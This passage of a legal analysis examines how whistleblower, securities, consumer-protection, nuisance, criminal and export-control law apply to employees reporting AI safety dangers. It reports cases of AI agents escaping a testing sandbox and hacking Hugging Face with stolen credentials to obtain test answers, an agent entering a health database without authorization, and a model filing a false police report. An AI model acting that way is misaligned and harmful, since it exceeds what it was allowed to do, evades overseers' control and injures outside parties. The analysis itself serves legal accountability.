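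Brink's did worse than KBR. Soon after the KBR case, an outside law firm sent Brink's lawyers a summary of it, with wording that would fix the same problem in Brink's contracts. A week later, Brink's revised its agreement for new employees, left out that wording, and added a $75,000 charge for anyone who disclosed confidential information without permission. The SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022) explains the harm this caused, which was that employees had to either identify themselves to the company as whistleblowers or risk the charge and the company's legal fees. A safety researcher at an AI company would face the same difficulty, because asking for consent to discuss a test result with the SEC would reveal who was about to report it and remove the protection of an anonymous tip.

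BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, similarly required employees to notify its legal department (Posner 2016). If OpenAI's contracts said what Kohn alleged, this violation is probably the easiest of the four to prove.

J.P. Morgan's securities business asked clients who received more than $1,000 in settlements or credits to keep the settlement and the underlying facts confidential. Clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it first, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Kohn went further with OpenAI, arguing that if the exit agreement violated Rule 21F-17, it was itself evidence of a securities violation, and that a ban on mentioning it therefore kept employees from reporting that violation. The reasoning is sound, but J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty is a poor guide to what OpenAI might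 have paid, because J.P. Morgan was a regulated broker silencing its own customers.

**Waiver of awards.** BlueLinx let departing employees file complaints with the SEC, but they had to give up any monetary award or lose their severance pay. The SEC objected that this removed an incentive Congress had deliberately created (SEC, *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2016).

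Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, used a similar waiver. Monolith was privately held, so being private would not have been a defense for OpenAI. The SEC (2023) warned both private and public companies not to discourage employees from talking to its staff.

### Has the SEC acted?

As of early December 2026, the SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over these agreements. The SEC staff's list of cases under the rule, last updated in April 2025, includes none against OpenAI. This doesn't mean the agency found the agreements lawful, because it investigates confidentially and often closes cases without saying so publicly. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still bring a case over agreements that employees signed in the spring of 2024.

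The SEC was enforcing the rule at the time. In September 2024, two months after Kohn's letter, it charged seven listed companies on a single day. In January 2025, it charged Two Sigma, an investment firm that had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with government agencies. The next case came in May 2026, and Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) identifies it as the first under the new chair, Paul Atkins.

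About 148 departing employees of Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, had signed agreements that let them talk to the SEC but waived any whistleblower award. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of no one deterred by it. Foot Locker had also begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, though some of its templates kept the clause for three more months. The company still had to pay a penalty. OpenAI has similarly argued in its defense that it never canceled anyone's equity and that it changed its documents. Based on *Foot Locker*, these facts might reduce a penalty but would not excuse the violation.

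Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the case shows. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) argues that the SEC is bringing fewer cases and paying fewer awards but still enforces Rule 21F-17 strictly, partly because violations are easy to identify and prove. The first claim is clearly right. The SEC's standalone enforcement actions fell from 303 to 235 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). There is very little evidence for the second claim, since the SEC brought only one Rule 21F-17 case in Atkins's first thirteen months.

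The penalty was also small. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that it came to $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a company with 1,000 improper agreements would pay $1 million, a negligible sum for a frontier AI company. The employee who reported it would get no award, because awards require sanctions of *more* than $1 million. Of the cases in the table, only J.P. Morgan's passed that threshold.

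### Trade-secret immunity

Even without an NDA, an employee who reveals a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution. Test results, training methods and the details of safeguards may be trade secrets. Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code grants immunity for confidential disclosures to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, if they are made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law."

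The immunity covers any suspected violation, so it applies to many more subjects than Rule 21F-17. An employee could use it to report deceptive advertising to the Federal Trade Commission or an illegal export to the Commerce Department. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It also allows them to file a trade secret in court under seal, and anyone who sues over retaliation can share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case.

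It has several gaps that matter for AI:

- Foreign officials are not on the list of recipients. An engineer who sends test results to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, cannot rely on the immunity.
- The word "solely" could cause trouble for someone who wants to report a violation and also to influence a debate about regulation.
- The immunity is from liability under trade-secret law. A company could still sue for breach of an NDA, and the employee would have to argue that public policy makes the contract unenforceable.
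- The immunity does not excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open.

The statute also bars an employer from recovering extra damages or legal fees from an employee in a federal trade-secret case if that employee's contract does not mention the immunity. Many companies therefore include a standard paragraph about it, but Epstein Becker Green's *DTSA Whistleblower Language May Be Required, But Is It Sufficient* uses the Brink's case to warn that this paragraph may not satisfy the SEC. Much confidential information is not a trade secret. For example, an email in which an executive admits that a safety claim was false may have no commercial value to a competitor, yet an NDA could easily cover it.

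Kohn's firm also cited the immunity in challenging OpenAI's agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. But the immunity is most useful to employees as a defense if the company sues them.

### The companies' agreements and policies since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Staff can report anonymously through a hotline, and the policy confirms that they may go to government agencies. In mid-2025, OpenAI was still the only frontier AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

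Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July 2024, a co-founder acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and promised that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that any future non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The policy addresses two of the defects that Kohn alleged at OpenAI.

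Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to use contracts that prevent covered safety staff from reporting the dangers the law lists. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. For other employees in California, Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already forbids policies that prevent reports of illegal conduct.

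A company does not fix a restrictive contract by publishing a more permissive policy. The SEC penalized Guggenheim Securities in 2021 because its compliance manual told employees to get approval before contacting a regulator, even though its code of conduct said they could report violations to the government. Brink's posted a generous statement of employees' rights on its website in 2019, three years before its settlement, but still had to contact everyone who had signed the old agreement. An employee has reason to read both the contract they signed and the company's current policy, since a later announcement may not have changed the contract.

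The clause the SEC had Brink's add to its contracts is a good standard for comparison. It lets employees communicate with any federal, state or local regulatory or law enforcement agency, and give it documents, without notifying the company or getting its approval. It also lets them keep any award and bars the company from making them pay for disclosing confidential information to an agency.

### How much this helps someone reporting a danger

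The complaint about OpenAI was much easier to prove than most reports about AI risk, because the evidence was a set of contracts that any SEC lawyer could read without help from a technical expert. Kohn did not have to show that a model was dangerous or that OpenAI had misled an investor. Kohn mentioned catastrophic risk only as a reason to act quickly.

But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. In the false assurance case, the employee can take the test results to the SEC despite an NDA, because the company may have deceived investors. In the silent release, the employee has no securities violation to report, so the rule leaves the NDA in force. The trade-secret immunity does not apply either, unless the employee suspects that the release broke some other law. NDAs may therefore restrict employees with the most alarming information more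 than they restrict others.

Supporters of the complaint could reply that striking down a broad clause helps everyone who signed it, whatever they want to report. Most employees do not check which agencies an exception covers. They remember that the company threatened their equity, and they keep quiet. OpenAI's retreat supports this reply. Less than two weeks after the company released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, several of them publicly signed the right-to-warn letter, in which they criticized AI companies over risks that mostly break no law.

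The reply is right about criticism but less so about evidence. A former employee free of a non-disparagement clause can say publicly that OpenAI tests its models too hastily, but still cannot publish test results, because the ordinary duty of confidentiality survives. In the silent release, an official would need to see those results.

A clause like the one at Brink's would help with that, because it is not limited to reports of illegal conduct. An employee with this clause could give the test results to a regulator without breaking the contract, even if the release was lawful. The wording might not cover the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, because it is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. The company could not sue the employee for breaking the contract, but it might still be free to fire them.

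## Consumer-protection, nuisance and criminal law

Consumer-protection law covers the safety claims that AI companies make to customers, even when nobody is buying or selling shares. A misleading claim in a blog post or published safety report can break the law even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. Some of these laws may also cover a dangerous practice that the company has described truthfully or never mentioned, which securities law generally does not.

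### Deceptive safety claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It does not have to prove intent or financial loss.

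A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests support the claim, it must have those tests. In 2025, the FTC charged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, with advertising the tool as 98 percent accurate when independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general content.

In an earlier case involving physical safety, Evolv Technologies sold AI-based security scanners to schools and claimed that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing at a school. Evolv settled by agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. A frontier company would be in a similar position if it advertised a safeguard against biological misuse that its own testers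 routinely got past.

Materiality works differently for consumers than for investors. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care that it could help a stranger make a weapon, but a hospital that runs the company's AI agents on its own network has an obvious reason to care whether they attack computers. Few customers of either kind read a company's safety framework, but that may not matter much, because the FTC has brought many cases over privacy policies that hardly anyone read.

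### Unfair practices

A practice can be unfair under Section 5 even if the company has said nothing false. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

International Harvester knew for years that hot fuel could spurt out of its gasoline tractors when a farmer opened the tank. In 1984, the FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive, but that its failure to warn farmers properly was unfair. This is a useful precedent for an employee whose company has released a dangerous model without disclosing the danger. The main difference is that the tractors endangered their users, while a biological weapon made with a model's help would mostly kill people who had never used the model.

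In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a website where users could create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Criminals used it to take money from strangers. The court held Neovi, which ran the site, responsible for the injury because it had built the system and kept running it despite many signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be responsible for crimes people commit with its model, at least after it learns of them.

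The FTC has since moved away from this kind of theory. In 2024, it charged Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly for supplying the means to deceive. It withdrew the resulting order in December 2025, reasoning that the mere possibility of misuse does not make a technology unlawful. *Neovi* is still good law in California, so an employee could reasonably believe that a dangerous release is unfair. But the current FTC seems unlikely to act on a report of one before someone has misused the model.

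### Reporting to the FTC

The FTC Act does not forbid retaliation, and the FTC pays no whistleblower awards. Members of Congress proposed adding a retaliation ban and awards in 2021, without success. Only the FTC can enforce the act, so an employee or customer cannot sue under it, though anyone may ask for an investigation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center did so with *In re OpenAI* (2024), a complaint alleging that OpenAI's practices were unfair and deceptive.

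The FTC has recently shown more interest in this kind of evidence. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of a consumer-protection investigation that began that summer. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law, and by early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of a violation. But an employee who contacts the agency now will reach staff who are already asking about safety incidents.

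### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices in California. Any one of the three is enough.

A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. For example, McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit accusing OpenAI of unfair competition because ChatGPT allegedly practices psychotherapy without a license. The unlawful branch adds little for a whistleblower, since Section 1102.5 already protects employees who report that the company broke the other law.

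A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. As under the FTC Act, the deception need not be intentional. Silence can also be fraudulent if the company had a duty to speak, and federal courts applying California law have recognized such a duty for some serious safety hazards. In *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), buyers said that the company had hidden a defect that made laptops overheat and catch fire. They lost because they had not plausibly alleged that Hewlett-Packard knew of the defect when it sold the laptops. An employee with dated test results could show that a company knew of a hazard at the time of sale, though a court might limit the duty to hazards that threaten the user.

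Unfairness is the least predictable of the three because California courts disagree about how to judge it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons for the practice, some require a conflict with a public policy stated in a specific law, and others apply the FTC's test. Under the first test, the benefit of releasing a model a month earlier would look small beside a serious risk of mass deaths. Under the second, a court might accept SB 53, which the legislature passed to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models, as the stated policy.

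This could matter a great deal under Section 1102.5 because the Unfair Competition Law is a state statute. If a dangerous release is "unfair," an employee who reports it is reporting a breach of law. The company would object that almost anything dangerous could then qualify, and that Section 1102.5 covers violations rather than dangers. A court that followed *Carter*, the case about the football coach's supplement, would probably be sympathetic to that objection. The employee's position is stronger if the report identifies a public policy that the practice offends.

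### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that governments have used against river pollution and blocked roads. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove it or pay for its removal.

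In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied the doctrine to lead paint. It held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when it was legal, despite knowing that it could poison children. The companies later settled for $305 million. An AI company that markets a model after reading alarming test results is similarly promoting a product despite signs of danger. But lead paint had already harmed many children by the time of the lawsuit, and a judge may hesitate to call a model a nuisance before it has hurt anyone.

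Courts in other states have been less receptive. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it feared that nuisance law would otherwise cover harm from almost any product.

A company could also respond to an employee's report by arguing that creating a nuisance does not violate a statute, since California's Civil Code mostly defines nuisances and sets out who may sue. Section 372 of the state's Penal Code counters this argument by making it a misdemeanor to maintain a public nuisance.

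### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during tests of how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment, or sandbox, where the company was testing them. According to Bonta's complaint, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), around 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging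 Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but Bonta alleges that it deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

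The deception theory is based on the difference between this record and what OpenAI told the public. The company had described robust monitoring and secure sandboxes and assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, including the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. The framework called for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly never put in place. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

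Under the nuisance theory, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers every computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments. This theory does not require a false statement, so it could cover experiments on models that OpenAI has never released, where there may be no customer to deceive. Many of the risks that worry safety researchers arise before release.

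Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications with the public, as a California court did in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company had to pay $302 million in that case.

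OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". According to a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organizations. These steps may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they do not answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were false. Other companies have also lost control of agents, but that does little to excuse a company for describing its own monitoring misleadingly.

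The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. An employee with the full list of incidents could therefore give the state something it has requested and says it has not received.

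No ruling had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026.

Other states have used similar theories to address harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court to enforce the state's deceptive-practices law and abate "a dangerous public nuisance". According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated cases on October 14, which Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

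### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

Four days before Bonta sued, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to the full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the case aims to stop the development of advanced AI systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

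The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan for preventing harm. They list several recent incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. In one, an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and in another, a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Much of the nonprofits' other evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable accidents. Such warnings help protect a company in a securities case, but here the nonprofits use them to show that the companies know how dangerous their work is.

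The companies can raise several objections that would be weaker against Attorney General Bonta. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state Supreme Court allowed an organization to meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatened its existing mission. The nonprofits may be able to show that they did the same.

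The order the nonprofits want, a halt to the development of advanced AI, is a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline an Unfair Competition Law case if deciding it would require setting complex economic policy, and whether to halt AI development is a very complex policy question. Even if the nonprofits are right about the danger, the court may well leave the remedy to the legislature. A judge could much more easily order one company to monitor its tests properly.

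### How much a pending lawsuit helps an employee

Neither suit changes the law, since a complaint contains only allegations. But Section 1102.5 requires only that an employee reasonably believe the company broke the law. If the state's attorney general has told a court that uncontrolled testing of dangerous models is an unfair practice and a public nuisance, a company will find it hard to argue that no reasonable engineer could believe the same.

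Bonta's suit supports an employee's report more than the nonprofits' suit does, because private groups often file ambitious claims to test the law. It helps most when the report resembles the state's allegations. An employee of another frontier company who finds that the company's AI agents have repeatedly escaped, or that it lacks monitoring it has advertised, could compare those facts directly with the allegations. The suit is less helpful to an employee who thinks a well-monitored model is too capable to release.

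The date of the report also matters. An employee who warned about escaped agents in June 2026 could not have relied on a lawsuit from November, although the suit might still help persuade a jury that the employee's belief was reasonable. If a judge rejects the nuisance theory next year, later reports will be harder to defend on that theory, but reports that were reasonable when made should remain protected.

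A court could well reject the claim. OpenAI could argue that nuisance law is no substitute for safety regulation, as the Oklahoma court held about opioids. It could say that its general promises about safety were puffery, or that Hugging Face, the main victim, can sue for itself. It could also argue that the legislature already decided in SB 53 what frontier developers must do. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another law clearly permits. But it also held that conduct is not lawful just because the legislature has failed to prohibit it. SB 53 does not permit companies to let agents attack other people's computers, so the argument based on it looks weak.

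Federal law can also displace claims under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed such claims by book authors against OpenAI because they overlapped with federal copyright law, according to Akin's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI safety, so OpenAI would struggle to make the same argument against a claim about AI safety.

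For an employee in California, the state attorney general is now an obvious recipient for a report about AI. When the office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

### Computer intrusion

An employee who sees a company's agents break into someone else's network will probably think first of the laws against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. It also punishes intentional damage and some reckless or accidental damage, but accidental damage counts only if it results from intentional access. These requirements make sense for human hackers, who generally know whose computer they are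 attacking. When an AI agent breaks into a network during a test, the people who started the test may have believed the target was simulated.

A company can be guilty of a crime that its employees or human agents commit while working for it. Software, including products called "AI agents", is not an agent in that legal sense, and no court appears to have treated a model's goals as a company's criminal intent. A prosecutor would therefore look for a person at the company with the required state of mind.

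Criminal liability could depend largely on the difference between "ignored" and "missed" in Bonta's complaint. If staff missed the signs that agents had escaped, they were at most careless. If a manager saw agents attacking an outside network and let them continue, a prosecutor could argue that the later access was intentional. The same argument might apply if managers strongly suspected an attack and deliberately avoided checking. An employee who can show when an alert arrived, who read it and when the test stopped has much better evidence of a crime than one who knows only that the attack happened.

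California's hacking statute, Section 502 of the Penal Code, is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company violated this section. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

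LASST also relies on Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

LASST is right that the new law removes an excuse, but that doesn't prove OpenAI acted knowingly. The law applies to civil cases and lets defendants make other arguments, including that they could not have foreseen the harm. If the court decides that running agents a company knows are likely to escape counts as "knowingly" causing access, Section 502 will become a much better basis for reports about AI. Until then, OpenAI has a serious argument that knowing about a risk is different from knowing about the access.

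### Biological weapons and other crimes

Laws on weapons raise the same problem when a stranger misuses a model. The federal statute on biological weapons covers people who knowingly develop, transfer or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. The statute on weapons instructions, which Devin Kim's lawyers cite against xAI, requires that the person sharing the information either intend it to be used for a violent crime or know that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. A company that releases a model to millions of people may be nearly certain that some of them are dangerous without knowing which ones.

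Prosecutors can also charge people who help others commit a crime, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat ordinary sellers as accomplices. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), a civil case, Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and did too little to stop them. The Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding the illegal sales. An AI company would surely cite that decision, but it would be less useful if the company had identified a user who was planning an attack and kept serving them.

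Some crimes require less. The table compares them with the laws above.

| Law | State of mind required | Main difficulty in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | Intentional access or intentional damage | Staff may not have known that agents had left the test |
| California Penal Code § 502 (hacking) | Knowingly accessing a computer or causing access, without permission | It is unclear whether knowing of the risk is enough |
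| 18 U.S.C. § 175 (biological weapons) | Knowledge, with a link to use as a weapon | A model is not a biological agent, and the company may not know who is misusing it |
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) (weapons instructions) | Intent that someone use them for violence, or knowledge of a recipient's plan | The company rarely knows a particular user's plan |
| Involuntary manslaughter, California Penal Code § 192 | Criminal negligence | Somebody must have died |
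| California Penal Code § 387 (concealed dangers) | Actual knowledge of a serious concealed danger | One of the agencies listed in the statute must regulate the danger |

After a disaster, a prosecutor might bring manslaughter charges. In 2020, the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter because its poorly maintained equipment had started a wildfire, although nobody at the company had wanted a fire. The case supports Bullock and Arnold's suspicion that broad criminal laws could be applied to an AI catastrophe, but it does little for an employee who reports the danger before anyone has died.

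Section 387 comes close to what that employee needs. It requires companies and managers who learn of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice to report it to the state's workplace-safety agency and warn affected employees, usually within 15 days. However, it covers only dangers under the authority of a listed regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and none of the listed regulators oversees AI models as such. If the legislature added an AI regulator to the list, companies and managers could commit a crime by staying silent about some dangerous capabilities.

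Hiding a safety incident from federal investigators can be a crime even if the incident itself was not. In 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation into the company's security by concealing a theft of user data. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025. The FTC is now asking AI companies about safety incidents, so an employee who learns that managers falsified records or deliberately hid them from the agency may have strong grounds to report a federal crime. An incomplete answer does not by itself show obstruction, because lawyers often dispute what a subpoena covers.

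### When retaliation is a federal crime

The federal law against punishing informants, 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), covers reports about even the "possible commission" of a federal offense. Although it dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it isn't limited to securities fraud or listed companies. It prohibits any harmful retaliation, including interference with a person's job or livelihood, so it could cover a campaign to stop other AI companies from hiring the employee.

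A report to a manager or the California attorney general does not qualify under this law, because neither is a federal law enforcement officer. Unlike Section 1102.5, the law does not protect reasonable mistakes. A report of a deceptive advertisement that breaks only Section 5 of the FTC Act would not qualify either, because that section is not a criminal law. Prosecutors must also prove that the employer knowingly acted in order to retaliate.

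An employee cannot sue directly under § 1513(e), but may be able to use a violation of it as part of a civil racketeering claim. Michael DeGuelle, who worked in the tax department at S.C. Johnson, said that the company had fired him for reporting tax fraud. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed him to use the alleged retaliation in such a claim. The claim also requires a pattern of related crimes, and DeGuelle eventually lost, so few employees will find this route practical. Section 1513(e) is more likely to help by deterring retaliation, since a manager may hesitate to fire someone who has spoken to the FBI if the penalty could be prison rather than a settlement paid by the company.

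### Silent release, false assurance and escaped agents

In the silent release, consumer-protection and nuisance law give the employee an argument that securities law does not. Releasing a model that greatly helps people make biological weapons, with safeguards known to be weak, could be an unfair practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits are making a similar argument, and *ConAgra* supports liability for knowingly promoting a dangerous product. The employee would still have to persuade a court that it was reasonable to believe the release was unlawful, even though no judge has accepted the theory for AI and nobody has yet been hurt. The employee has a real chance of protection, but the company's lawyers would contest it hard. The criminal statutes would help the employee very little.

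The false assurance is a fairly ordinary deception case, since the company's own results contradict what it told the public. A deception claim doesn't require intent or a sale of shares, so it may be a better basis than securities fraud when a private company made the statement only on its website. The company could argue that consumers would not have acted differently, but the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The employee can send the evidence to the FTC, the attorney general or both.

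What an employee can report about escaped agents depends partly on timing. After an attack, the employee can report a possible hacking offense, an unfair practice and a nuisance, and can cite Bonta's suit in support of the last two. Before an attack, there may be no intrusion to report, and an employee who warns that a sandbox is weak is mostly predicting one. But if the company has told the public that it monitors its agents continuously, and it doesn't, it has already deceived the public, even if no agent has escaped. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the government in early July 2026 would probably have been safer reporting the missing monitoring than the attack they feared.

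## Export-control law

Export-control law restricts what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. In June 2026, the federal government used it to restrict access to two AI models because of what they could do. This was the first known case of its kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). During the eighteen days the restriction was in force, an employee who saw a foreign national using either model without a license could report a breach of federal law, although the same use was legal before and after.

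### How the rules work

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Military equipment comes under separate State Department rules.

BIS publishes a list of controlled items, which includes advanced AI chips, some dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going. Unlisted items usually don't need a license, but they do if they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or are intended for a prohibited use such as a biological weapons program.

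Technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology to an engineer who is a citizen of India, the regulations treat this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The company needs a license if it would need one to send the technology to India. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens, U.S. permanent residents, or refugees. Frontier AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a breach could happen within an office, where colleagues might notice it.

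BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. According to Lawfare, these "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS is using them more often and has sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia. The letters are confidential, so an employee may not know that a control exists.

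BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company intended to break the rules. This makes an export violation easier to identify than the hacking and weapons offenses, which depend on what someone at the company knew. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### Model weights since January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to much of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule also set security standards for weights stored abroad. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it.

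Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It is unclear whether BIS then formally rescinded it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions only a policy of non-enforcement. This could matter to a whistleblower, because a rule remains a regulation even if the agency declines to enforce it. But a company would argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a rule the government had publicly abandoned, so an employee with any other basis for a report would do better to use that basis instead.

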